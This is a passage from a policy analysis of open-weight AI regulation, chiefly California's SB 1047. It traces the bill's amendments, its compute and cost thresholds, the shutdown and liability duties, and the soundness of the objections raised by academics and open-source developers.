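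Z.ai staff helped write that framework, a good sign of how far the debate had moved. It recommends staged release and access for vetted researchers, much as Seger and colleagues had in 2023, and says that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Staging gave defenders some time but did not limit what people could do with the weights afterwards.

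Seger had not come to oppose openness. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), she says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, which was also Jeremy Howard's main argument against licences.

### Does the critics' 2024 judgement still hold?

Kapoor and colleagues were right that nobody had shown that the open language models of early 2024 added much to the risk of hacking or biological attack. Those who wanted to restrict models at the level of Llama 2 had not made their case.

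The judgement no longer holds for hacking. It depended on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence, which is in serious doubt now that a model can build a complete attack by itself. It also depended on closed models offering little extra protection. By 2026 their developers could screen requests and ban users, and Anthropic's tests suggest that these safeguards now stop at least the simple tricks that work on GLM-5.3. Defenders still get the best tools first, but only by months, and many organisations take longer than that to repair their systems. The marginal risk of releasing a model like GLM-5.3 is therefore probably substantial, although nobody has measured it in actual losses, and defenders can use the same weights to find and fix flaws.

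The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and noted that users who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards. But a count of blocked questions does not show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The 2023 pandemic study had the same problem. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. The critics' reassurance about hacking is out of date, but their complaint about method is as valid as it was in 2024.

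## What did California's SB 1047 require of open-model developers?

In 2024, when most plans to restrict open models were still comments and blueprints, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. According to the dates printed on the bill, whose final title was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), legislators amended it ten times in five months. A claim about SB 1047 may therefore be true of only some versions.

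### Authors, sponsors and votes

Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco in the state senate, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern later joined as coauthors. California bills often also have sponsors, outside organisations that work with the author and campaign for the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice were safety advocates, while Economic Security California Action put more emphasis on corporate power. In its *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director accused Big Tech of putting "profits over the public interest". Jeremy Howard had opposed licences out of a similar worry about concentrated power.

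The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. After the Assembly amended it, the bill passed by narrower margins, 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day, according to the wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so none of its duties applied.

### Which models were covered?

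The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced in February, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It also covered models that could be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, however little compute they had used. This second test was meant to account for better algorithms, but it would also have brought models trained with less compute under the bill as the field advanced. It might have covered a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold.

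By 5 June a cost test had replaced the benchmark test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, priced at average cloud rates when training began. The cost test was the stricter of the two, since at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would buy more, so the bill would not have spread to small developers as a fixed compute threshold does. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

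The Assembly committee wrote that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute required for the bill to cover them. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, the bill covered no existing model, open or closed.

### From a safety determination to a safety protocol

In February the central duty was a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A hazardous capability meant being useful for any of the following:

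- making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage
- $500 million of damage from crimes the model committed autonomously
- other threats of comparable severity

A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, which is close to marginal risk. But the developer also had to allow for a safety margin and for changes others might make to the model after training.

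A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights, be able to shut the model down, and test the model after training. If the test results supported the determination, the developer could make it then. An April version of the bill added protection for good-faith errors, provided that the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

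Later that month legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the committee's analysis, complained that developers had to judge a model before it existed and that this would stop them training frontier models. The objection to the timing was fair, but the Chamber was wrong about training, because the February text let developers train without the determination if they followed the protocol. The committee abolished the exemption anyway, reasoning that the bill treated all models of this size as potentially dangerous. This added to open developers' burden, because they now had to meet the full set of duties even for a covered model that was plainly harmless.

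In the final text, a developer of a covered model had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, publish a redacted copy, and review it every year
- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", broadly one of the catastrophes listed above, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests
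- take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

It also could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

The June text still required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The August text lowered this to "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document apparently written by the bill's supporters, explains this as the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. This is the ordinary test for negligence, and a developer could meet it even if its model did harm.

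No version of the bill required developers to get a government licence. The June amendments came closest. From 2028, they would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text kept the yearly audit but dropped the certificate.

### The shutdown duty

The worst provision for open developers in the February text was the definition of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person". The text did not specify which person. If it meant the developer, the shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies, but if it meant anyone who had a copy, no developer could publish weights and comply. The duty ended once the developer made a positive safety determination, so it threatened only open models for which developers could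 not make one.

The 5 June version tried to exclude from the shutdown duty any copies obtained under a standard licence that the recipient had not negotiated, which is how open models circulate. The Chamber rightly called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The committee's amendments of 20 June replaced it with a simpler rule that applied the duty only to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, this exempted downloaded copies outside the developer's control. The committee was therefore right, under that wording, to tell open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The final text applied the same limit to the original model as well.

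### Enforcement, whistleblowers and public computing

Under the February text, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later violations up to 30 percent. The attorney general did not have to show that anyone had been hurt. The final text applied the same percentages to the cost of training compute alone. It also limited these penalties to violations from 2026 onwards that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was a lower bar than critical harm, which the blogger thezvi wrongly gives as the requirement for a fine in *Guide to SB 1047*. Courts could also award damages, which after a catastrophe would be far larger than any penalty.

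The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. The division's advisory committee on open-source AI could have suggested tax credits for open models too small to be covered. The August amendments dropped the division and moved enforcement to the attorney general. They also removed the perjury provision, leaving only civil penalties for false statements, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over some of the division's powers, setting compute thresholds and audit rules with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have one seat for the open-source community.

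Amendments expanded the bill's whistleblower protections while narrowing other provisions. The first version barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general. By August, the bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered warnings about dangerous models too small to fall under its other provisions. The bill also required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

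Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips Meta used for Llama 2. No university in the surveys of academic hardware had a cluster close to that size.

The bill's main offer to academics was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The February version required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create it. The final version required only a plan from a 14-member consortium that included universities, with the University of California as the preferred host. Both versions made CalCompute depend on funding that the legislature had not yet approved.

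### What changed for open models

| Provision | Introduced, 7 February | June amendments | Passed, 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person", unless the developer had cleared the model | 20 June: the model itself, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility to whoever does it | No threshold | 5 June: more than 25% of the original compute; 20 June: at least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
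| Certainty required | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| State agency | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | No division; nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Perjury | Applied to safety certifications | Applied to compliance certifications | Removed |

Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, that Wiener presented the $10 million threshold and the words "controlled by the developer" as answers to open-source developers' concerns. Both were real concessions, though their value varied by developer.

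### Three cases

Suppose that a company has published the weights of a covered model. (If the starting model is not covered, as with every open model in August 2024, fine-tuning it brings no duties under the final text unless the new training is itself large enough to pass the main test.)

A university lab downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on four A100s for a month. At the highest list price that Kapoor and Narayanan gave, this costs:

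4 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours × $4.10 ≈ $11,800

Under the February version, the lab's model would have been a derivative, and nearly all the duties fell on the developer of the original. A few, such as reporting incidents, applied to the developer of any "covered model", and the text did not make clear whether a powerful derivative counted. The company might also have imposed conditions on the lab, because the bill required developers that had not cleared a model to set reasonable requirements for people who built on it. Under the final text, the lab clearly owed nothing, because it had spent only about a thousandth of the $10 million threshold and so was not a developer. Under both versions, the main risk to the lab was that the company might decide not to publish the weights.

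A start-up spends $12 million on fine-tuning the same model. The February text had no fine-tuning threshold, so this too was a derivative, and the start-up was in much the same position as the lab. Under the final text it passes the cost test, and a quick reading might suggest that it has become a developer with duties of its own. But it must pass the compute test as well. At $70 million for 10^26 operations:

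$12 million ÷ $70 million × 10^26 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over half of the 3 × 10^25 operations required, so the start-up has no obligations and the original company remains responsible for the modified model. But if computing prices halved every two years, $12 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations by early 2026, and the start-up would then need its own protocol, auditor and yearly statement. The state could also lower the compute threshold starting in 2027.

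The bill is most demanding in the third case, a company that spends $150 million on training a model and wants to publish the weights. That buys about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so both versions of the bill cover the model. Under the February version, the company's duties depended on the safety determination. If the company could rule out hazardous capabilities, even after fine-tuning by others, it could publish with few further duties. Otherwise, it had to prevent individuals from using the model or any derivative to cause a critical harm, which nobody can do once the weights are public. It might also have had to be able to shut down every copy.

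The final text gave this company no quick exemption, but it no longer required anything impossible. The company had to write the protocol, run the tests, pay the auditor and publish redacted reports, even if the model proved harmless. This would cost little compared with the $150 million spent on training. The company could then release the weights if it had taken reasonable care and no unreasonable risk remained. The maximum penalty was $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, plus any damages.

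### What would reasonable care have meant for published weights?

The phrase "controlled by a developer" limited the shutdown duty and the reporting of incidents involving derivatives. The duty to install safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases had no such limit and applied to "covered model derivatives" wherever they were running. A company that had published its weights therefore still had to take reasonable care over what other people's copies might do.

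Most of that care would have to come before release. The protocol had to describe how the company's tests accounted for later modification, so the company would presumably fine-tune the model itself and try to strip its safeguards. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data or give security researchers early access. If thorough tests revealed nothing dangerous, the company would have a good defence. But if they showed that the model could help make a biological weapon once its refusals were removed, a court could easily decide that the only reasonable course was to keep the weights private. The final text therefore probably amounted to a ban on openly releasing such a model, though no clause explicitly banned it. Safety advocates would regard that as the bill's purpose.

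A model that passes careful tests but later turns out to be dangerous falls between these two cases. The Assembly committee recognised this problem in June. The bill made the original developer responsible for derivatives fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. But according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, or about 65 million times as many. No developer could test everything that others might do within the bill's fine-tuning limit, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Its remedy was to let the state adjust the thresholds later. The change to a reasonable care standard in August helped more, because a developer no longer had to be sure of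 the outcome.

The final text listed four factors that a court should consider, which it described as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". The comparison could have hurt open developers, because most of their peers at the frontier kept their weights private and so had controls that open developers lacked. Under the text, a court could have asked only what an open developer could reasonably do, or it could have counted the missing controls against the developer.

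A company also could not have protected itself through its licence terms, because the bill voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access. Supporters replied in their summary that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. That is a fair answer to the charge that the bill invented a new kind of liability, but it leaves unclear how much care is enough when the product is a file that anyone can alter.

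The bill would have helped developers by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. According to the summary, judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. The bill therefore included the critics' own test of marginal risk, but a company would have had to argue that it met the test after a disaster, when the losses were already known.

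The final definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out the cheapest and most likely form of misuse, because a copy whose safeguards someone had stripped for a few hundred dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The supporters' summary nonetheless described a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court could probably still have held the company responsible, because the original model might have "materially enabled" the harm and the protocol had to address the removal of safeguards.

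Official guidance might have settled some of this, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue it, a year after the audits and the main penalties were due to begin.

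## Who in academia and open source opposed SB 1047, and were their objections sound?

At first, most of the formal opposition to SB 1047 came from business. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 outright opponents, all companies or business groups. The best-known academics and open-source organisations mostly joined in August and September, after legislators had amended the bill several times.

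The date of each document therefore matters. Critics who wrote in early August were responding to the 3 July version, which still had the "reasonable assurance" standard and the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed both, so critics who wrote in September were responding to a milder bill.

### The critics and their demands

The most influential criticism came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the deep learning boom. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024, she argued that SB 1047 would hurt academia, the public sector and "little tech". She wrote that she was not against governing AI, and offered to work with Senator Wiener on better legislation.

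The same week, researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC) issued a statement opposing the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, quoted it approvingly but did not report how many had signed. The University of California signatories included faculty, while those from Stanford and USC were postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. The signatories expected the bill to do broad harm "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits".

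Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a friendlier letter on 8 August. They thanked his staff for listening, praised the plan for a public computing cluster, and set out four parts of the bill they wanted him to change. But they wrote that the bill needed significant changes to its "fundamental structure".

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, called for a veto in a short statement. It wrote that the concerns it had raised in May "remain", but did not say which of them the later amendments had failed to resolve.

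*Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Governor Newsom, has the longest list of names, with 228 entries, though at least four people appear twice. The page's last update is dated 16 September 2023, an obvious error for 2024. Three Berkeley computer scientists, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, head the list, and Yann LeCun is number 208. Nine entries are for professors, about a dozen are for students or people in other university posts, and about 80 are for founders or chief executives, mostly of start-ups.

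Two earlier critics of safety regulation also opposed the bill. Andrew Ng objected chiefly to its definition of hazardous capability in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, and he called the bill an attack on open source in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Jeremy Howard wanted legislators to regulate the deployment of models in products but not the release of weights.

Mozilla and its partners wanted amendments, and so did Howard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered in June as willing to support the bill if legislators amended it. The campus researchers, the AI Alliance and the September signatories wanted the bill to fail. Li rejected the bill as it stood but did not call for an end to the effort. By September, though, Newsom could only sign the bill or veto it. Anyone who still wanted amendments had to choose a side, so the 228 signatories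 probably include some who would have accepted a narrower law.

### The shutdown duty

Li wrote that SB 1047 would require a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold. She argued that developers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody might delete them.

Li's claim was already wrong when she published it, because the June amendments had exempted downloaded copies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported the first of those amendments at the time. Marcus pointed out the exemption in an open letter to Li. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) wrote in Fortune on 15 August that the exemption was meant to let open-source developers comply.

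Like Li, CalChamber described an old version of the bill in the article that praised her essay. It told its members that developers would have to make a positive safety determination before training, a procedure the Assembly committee had removed in June. It also said the new division would be in the Department of Technology, although the committee had moved it to another agency. CalChamber had professional lobbyists following the bill, so its mistakes are harder to excuse than Li's.

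Her fear of deletion had some basis in the bill. According to the committee's summary of the June text, the attorney general could ask a court to order the deletion of a covered model and its weights, but only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. An order against the developer could hardly have removed copies from other people's computers. The final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), no longer mentions deletion, although a court could still have issued injunctions.

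### Responsibility for other people's changes

Li also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, although no developer can predict every possible use. Marcus replied that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It covered critical harms such as mass casualties and required only "reasonable safeguards" against them.

Marcus was right that SB 1047 would not have made developers liable for ordinary fraud or a defamatory chatbot, but he quoted the milder of two standards in the bill. The other required a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee itself doubted that developers could be responsible for everything others might do by fine-tuning their models. This objection was therefore sound in early August, except for Li's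 claim about "every possible use".

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made the point more carefully. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a ransom note needs no special help from the software, and the bill already excluded harm from publicly accessible information. Their specific requests were better, and most of them had some effect:

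| What the three organisations asked for | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| A clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" | Replaced it with reasonable care, a familiar legal standard |
| A second look at the duty to identify tests that would give such assurance, especially for derivatives | Required a procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risks, still including derivatives |
| Clear rules for how the Frontier Model Division would update thresholds, with outside consultation | Abolished the division, gave the task to an existing agency, and required a board's approval and input from the open-source community |
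| A broader definition of an open-source model | Removed the definition altogether |

The third request was partly out of date, because the June text already required the division to consult academics, industry and the open-source community. The second request mattered most to open-source developers, and legislators only partly granted it.

Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by opponents of the bill, overstated developers' duties by claiming that they would have to prevent "downstream modifications" of large open models. The June text required protection against unsafe modifications, but only for the model itself and derivatives under the developer's control, not for copies downloaded by strangers. Developers also had a more general duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks from any derivative. This was a real burden, though not the impossible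 one Context Fund described.

The August amendments led some critics to a different argument, about the bill's standard of reasonable care. In a message attached to the veto letter, Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, wrote that the standard was "insufficiently clear". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, expected it to stop safety practices from changing, because the safest course for a company would be to copy its competitors. The final text only partly supports him. It required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to others, so a better protocol would have counted in the developer's favour. But a company that tried an unusual method and suffered a disaster would have found that method harder to defend than a standard one.

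Supporters acknowledged that the bill would burden open release. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He cited an open model that people were using to generate sexual images of children. Its developer had forbidden this use but could no longer stop it. He thought a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk was acceptable. He and Li therefore agreed that the bill might lead a company to withhold some future model, but Bengio thought this would show that the bill was working properly.

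### Thresholds and small companies

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary and said it covered models that either passed a set amount of computing power "or cost $100 million to train". The "or" is a mistake, because a model had to meet both conditions to be covered, according to the law firm Orrick's (2024) summary of the bill as it stood on 19 July.

Li was right that nobody had shown why danger should begin at 10^26 operations, as Sara Hooker had argued in more detail the month before. But an arbitrary threshold does not hurt people whose models are far below it, and the $100 million cost threshold excluded nearly everyone Li was worried about. Marcus remarked that companies that can spend that much on one training run are "not exactly 'little-tech'".

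Mozilla and its partners worried more about the future. They expected start-ups and academics to pass the compute threshold soon, and noted that the state could change it from 2027. Both points were true of the compute threshold, but Mozilla and its partners left out the cost threshold, which only the legislature could lower.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, signed by several think tanks, made a better case. It accepted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The letter uses the title the bill had when Wiener introduced it, and the benchmark test in that version would have reached more and more open models over time. The criticism became much weaker once legislators replaced that test with the cost test.

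Many founders who signed the veto letter feared for their own companies. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, a start-up that fine-tunes open models, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024) noted that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Moving offices would therefore not have helped a company that the bill covered, and a company that it did not cover had no legal reason to leave.

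Enforcement would also have been limited. Kagan, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, expected the attorney general to pursue only "extraordinarily important cases". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) said developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat. That was nearly right, but the final text also penalized retaliation against whistleblowers, even where there was no harm or imminent threat.

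These small companies reasonably feared that the bill would affect their suppliers. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote to Newsom that open-source developers rely on models that large organisations train, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish the weights. The $100 million threshold doesn't address this fear, because the suppliers are the companies that would exceed it.

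### Were the risks speculative?

The campus researchers objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment", as CalChamber quoted them. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar complaint in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. According to CalChamber, she thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Li also complained that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes.

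Li and Lofgren were right about what the bill left out. But a law against one kind of harm does not prevent a legislature from acting on another, and California passed several bills on deepfakes that same summer. Their objection is to the legislature's priorities, and it is a weak reason to reject SB 1047.

The complaint about testing was more serious. The July text depended on developers being able to name tests good enough to provide reasonable assurance about rare catastrophes, and in 2024 no one had validated such tests. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that companies would have to follow guidance that did not yet exist. She was right about the science, but her point about guidance was apparently out of date, because the June amendments had changed the bill so that developers only had to consider the guidance. The August change to a reasonable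 care standard made the bill easier to defend on this point, since a careful developer could meet that standard with imperfect tests.

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell responded in their joint letter to the charge that the risks were speculative. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them "probable and significant enough" to justify tests and precautions. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument overlooks that companies would have to pay for protocols, tests and auditors even if the danger was imaginary, and that a court could still misjudge a real accident.

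They also slightly understated the bill's requirements. They told Newsom that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk, but the June amendments had added compulsory outside audits from 2028. They were right that companies needed no government agency's permission to train or deploy a model.

In September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the bill. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). People who work on unreleased models may know things that academics do not, so their opinion deserves some weight. But their statement was still an opinion and did not supply the measurements that the campus researchers found missing.

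It was fair to call most of the harms in the bill "hypothetical" on the evidence of 2024. It is less fair for cyberattacks now that open models can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Some of the 228 signatories made much bolder claims. Rohan Tandon, a manager at a software company, dismissed AI as "overblown marketing" and did not expect real machine intelligence within 100 years. That forecast looks very poor after two years of progress.

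Zachary Kallenborn, a security analyst, raised a more useful point in his message. He thought AI risks were worth worrying about but objected that the bill covered weapons causing "mass casualty" events, not only catastrophic ones. The final text set a threshold of $500 million for property damage but gave no number of deaths for mass casualties, so a prosecutor and a developer could have disagreed widely about how many deaths qualified.

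### Would the bill have harmed universities?

Li's strongest prediction was that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI", partly because it would cut students off from open models and partly because universities might one day pass the threshold themselves.

The second danger was remote. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold in 2024, but argued that they would exceed it if public investment in academic AI grew. To exceed it, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model, when the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs. A public university might not have counted as a developer at all. The bill defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". That wording could be read to exclude government bodies, so the bill might have covered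 Stanford but not the University of California.

William Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote to Newsom that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes. He was probably thinking of CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be housed preferably within the University of California. But that provision would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it, and the university could have accepted private donations for the cluster.

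The loss of open models was a more realistic threat. Among the campus researchers' complaints was "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". Unlike Li, they knew that the bill spared existing models and expected that protection to run out. A rough calculation supports them. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the training compute of Meta's largest open model rose from 8.4 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP:

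(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (8.4 × 10^23) ≈ 45

At Heim and Koessler's estimated prices, the bill's cost threshold was at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP:

(1.4 × 10^26) ÷ (3.8 × 10^25) ≈ 3.7

Meta's training compute had grown 45-fold in a year, and the threshold was less than four times the compute used to train its latest model. Its next model could easily have crossed the threshold.

It is harder to say whether Meta would then have kept the weights private. A cautious legal department might have decided against release even if the tests found nothing. But Meta might still have published the weights, since it had a strong commercial reason to do so and could afford the tests.

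Most university labs would have lost less than Li feared even if Meta had stopped releasing its largest models. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Four A100 GPUs have at most 320 gigabytes of memory. Compression can make the model small enough to run on them, but they have too little memory for ordinary fine-tuning. Most academics work with much smaller models. The bill would not have covered a smaller model that Meta trained separately, because it would not have been a copy of the large one.

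The harm would have fallen mainly on better-equipped groups that study the most capable open models. Gonzalez, the second signatory of the veto letter, pointed out that their work includes research on AI safety. This would have been a real loss, and the bill's supporters seldom discussed it. Marcus answered Li's concern for academia by citing the $100 million threshold, but that didn't address many academics' worry about depending on other people's models. Still, "death knell" greatly exaggerated the harm.

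### Ties on the opposing side

Li had a financial interest that Fortune did not mention. Earlier in 2024 she had founded World Labs, a start-up building AI models of three-dimensional space. One of its main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, four days before Li's essay appeared, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Fortune's author note described Li only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI".

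Readers should have been told about the tie, but it is weak evidence about her motives. There is no sign that the investors drafted her essay. She had helped plan a national computing resource for researchers several years before World Labs existed, so her concern for academic access was not new. The bill would probably not have covered her company. World Labs announced in September that it had raised $230 million, and a single covered model would have cost more than two-fifths of that.

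The AI Alliance had a more direct interest, because Meta was the company most likely to have a covered open model. The alliance's founding members and collaborators also included Berkeley, Cornell, Yale and Hugging Face, but membership does not show that a university's researchers agreed with the statement. Hugging Face had asked for amendments in its own name a few weeks before the alliance asked for a veto.

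University affiliations on the veto letter could also conceal business ties. LeCun signed as a New York University professor although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Stoica and Zaharia signed as Berkeley academics, but they had also co-founded Databricks, a data company that had Andreessen Horowitz as one of its earliest investors. Among the other signatories, three listed Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm as their employer, about a dozen worked for other investment firms, and four worked for Meta or IBM. Nine of the 228 entries came from one start-up, Kindo, and three of those were repeats.

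The messages to Newsom show some coordination. Three of them, from Gonzalez, from an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from the head of a start-up, contain the sentence "This bill will kill open-source development of models", with small additions. The senders may have copied it from one another or from a common source. Twelve other messages contain only an automatic placeholder with the sender's name. The repeated wording and the placeholders make the list weaker evidence of 228 separate judgements about the bill's text, though both are normal for an online petition and people often borrow words for opinions they really hold.

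Politicians gave the academics' arguments a wider audience. On 16 August the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, calling for laws that would let "small entrepreneurs and academia - not big tech" dominate, as Publicnow reported. She recommended Li as an authority and repeated Li's warning about unintended consequences, a day after Bengio, writing in the same magazine as Li, had corrected the main factual mistake in her essay. Three days later, several House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly, citing Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness and a Stanford paper questioning whether models really gain new abilities suddenly. They wrote that the paper had "debunked" the idea, which was too strong because researchers still disputed the question.

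### Ties among the supporters

The supporters had financial ties of their own. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley had each received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The list of registered supporters that the Assembly committee published in June included many small AI safety organisations, several of which relied on the same few donors. It also included the Latino Community Foundation and the Service Employees International Union, a large trade union, so the bill's support extended beyond AI safety groups.

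Jan Alberts, who signed the veto letter, accused supporters of founding companies to profit from the bill. This probably referred to Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had helped found it, and mandatory testing could have brought it customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024 after critics pointed this out. That removed the immediate conflict of interest, but he would have done better to avoid one while his organisation was sponsoring the bill.

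Fortune disclosed in a note on Bengio's reply to Li that Wiener's office had facilitated it. No one has shown as close a connection between Li's essay and a campaign. Few people would conclude that Bengio was insincere, since he had been warning about the same risks for more than a year, and Li deserves the same presumption of sincerity.

The employees who supported SB 1047 provide better evidence of sincerity, because some of them worked for OpenAI and Meta, which both opposed it. These employees could not have expected their employers to thank them for signing, and those who held shares might have lost money if the bill had slowed their companies down. But Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI and two Nvidia researchers signed the veto letter, so employees disagreed within the industry and even within OpenAI.

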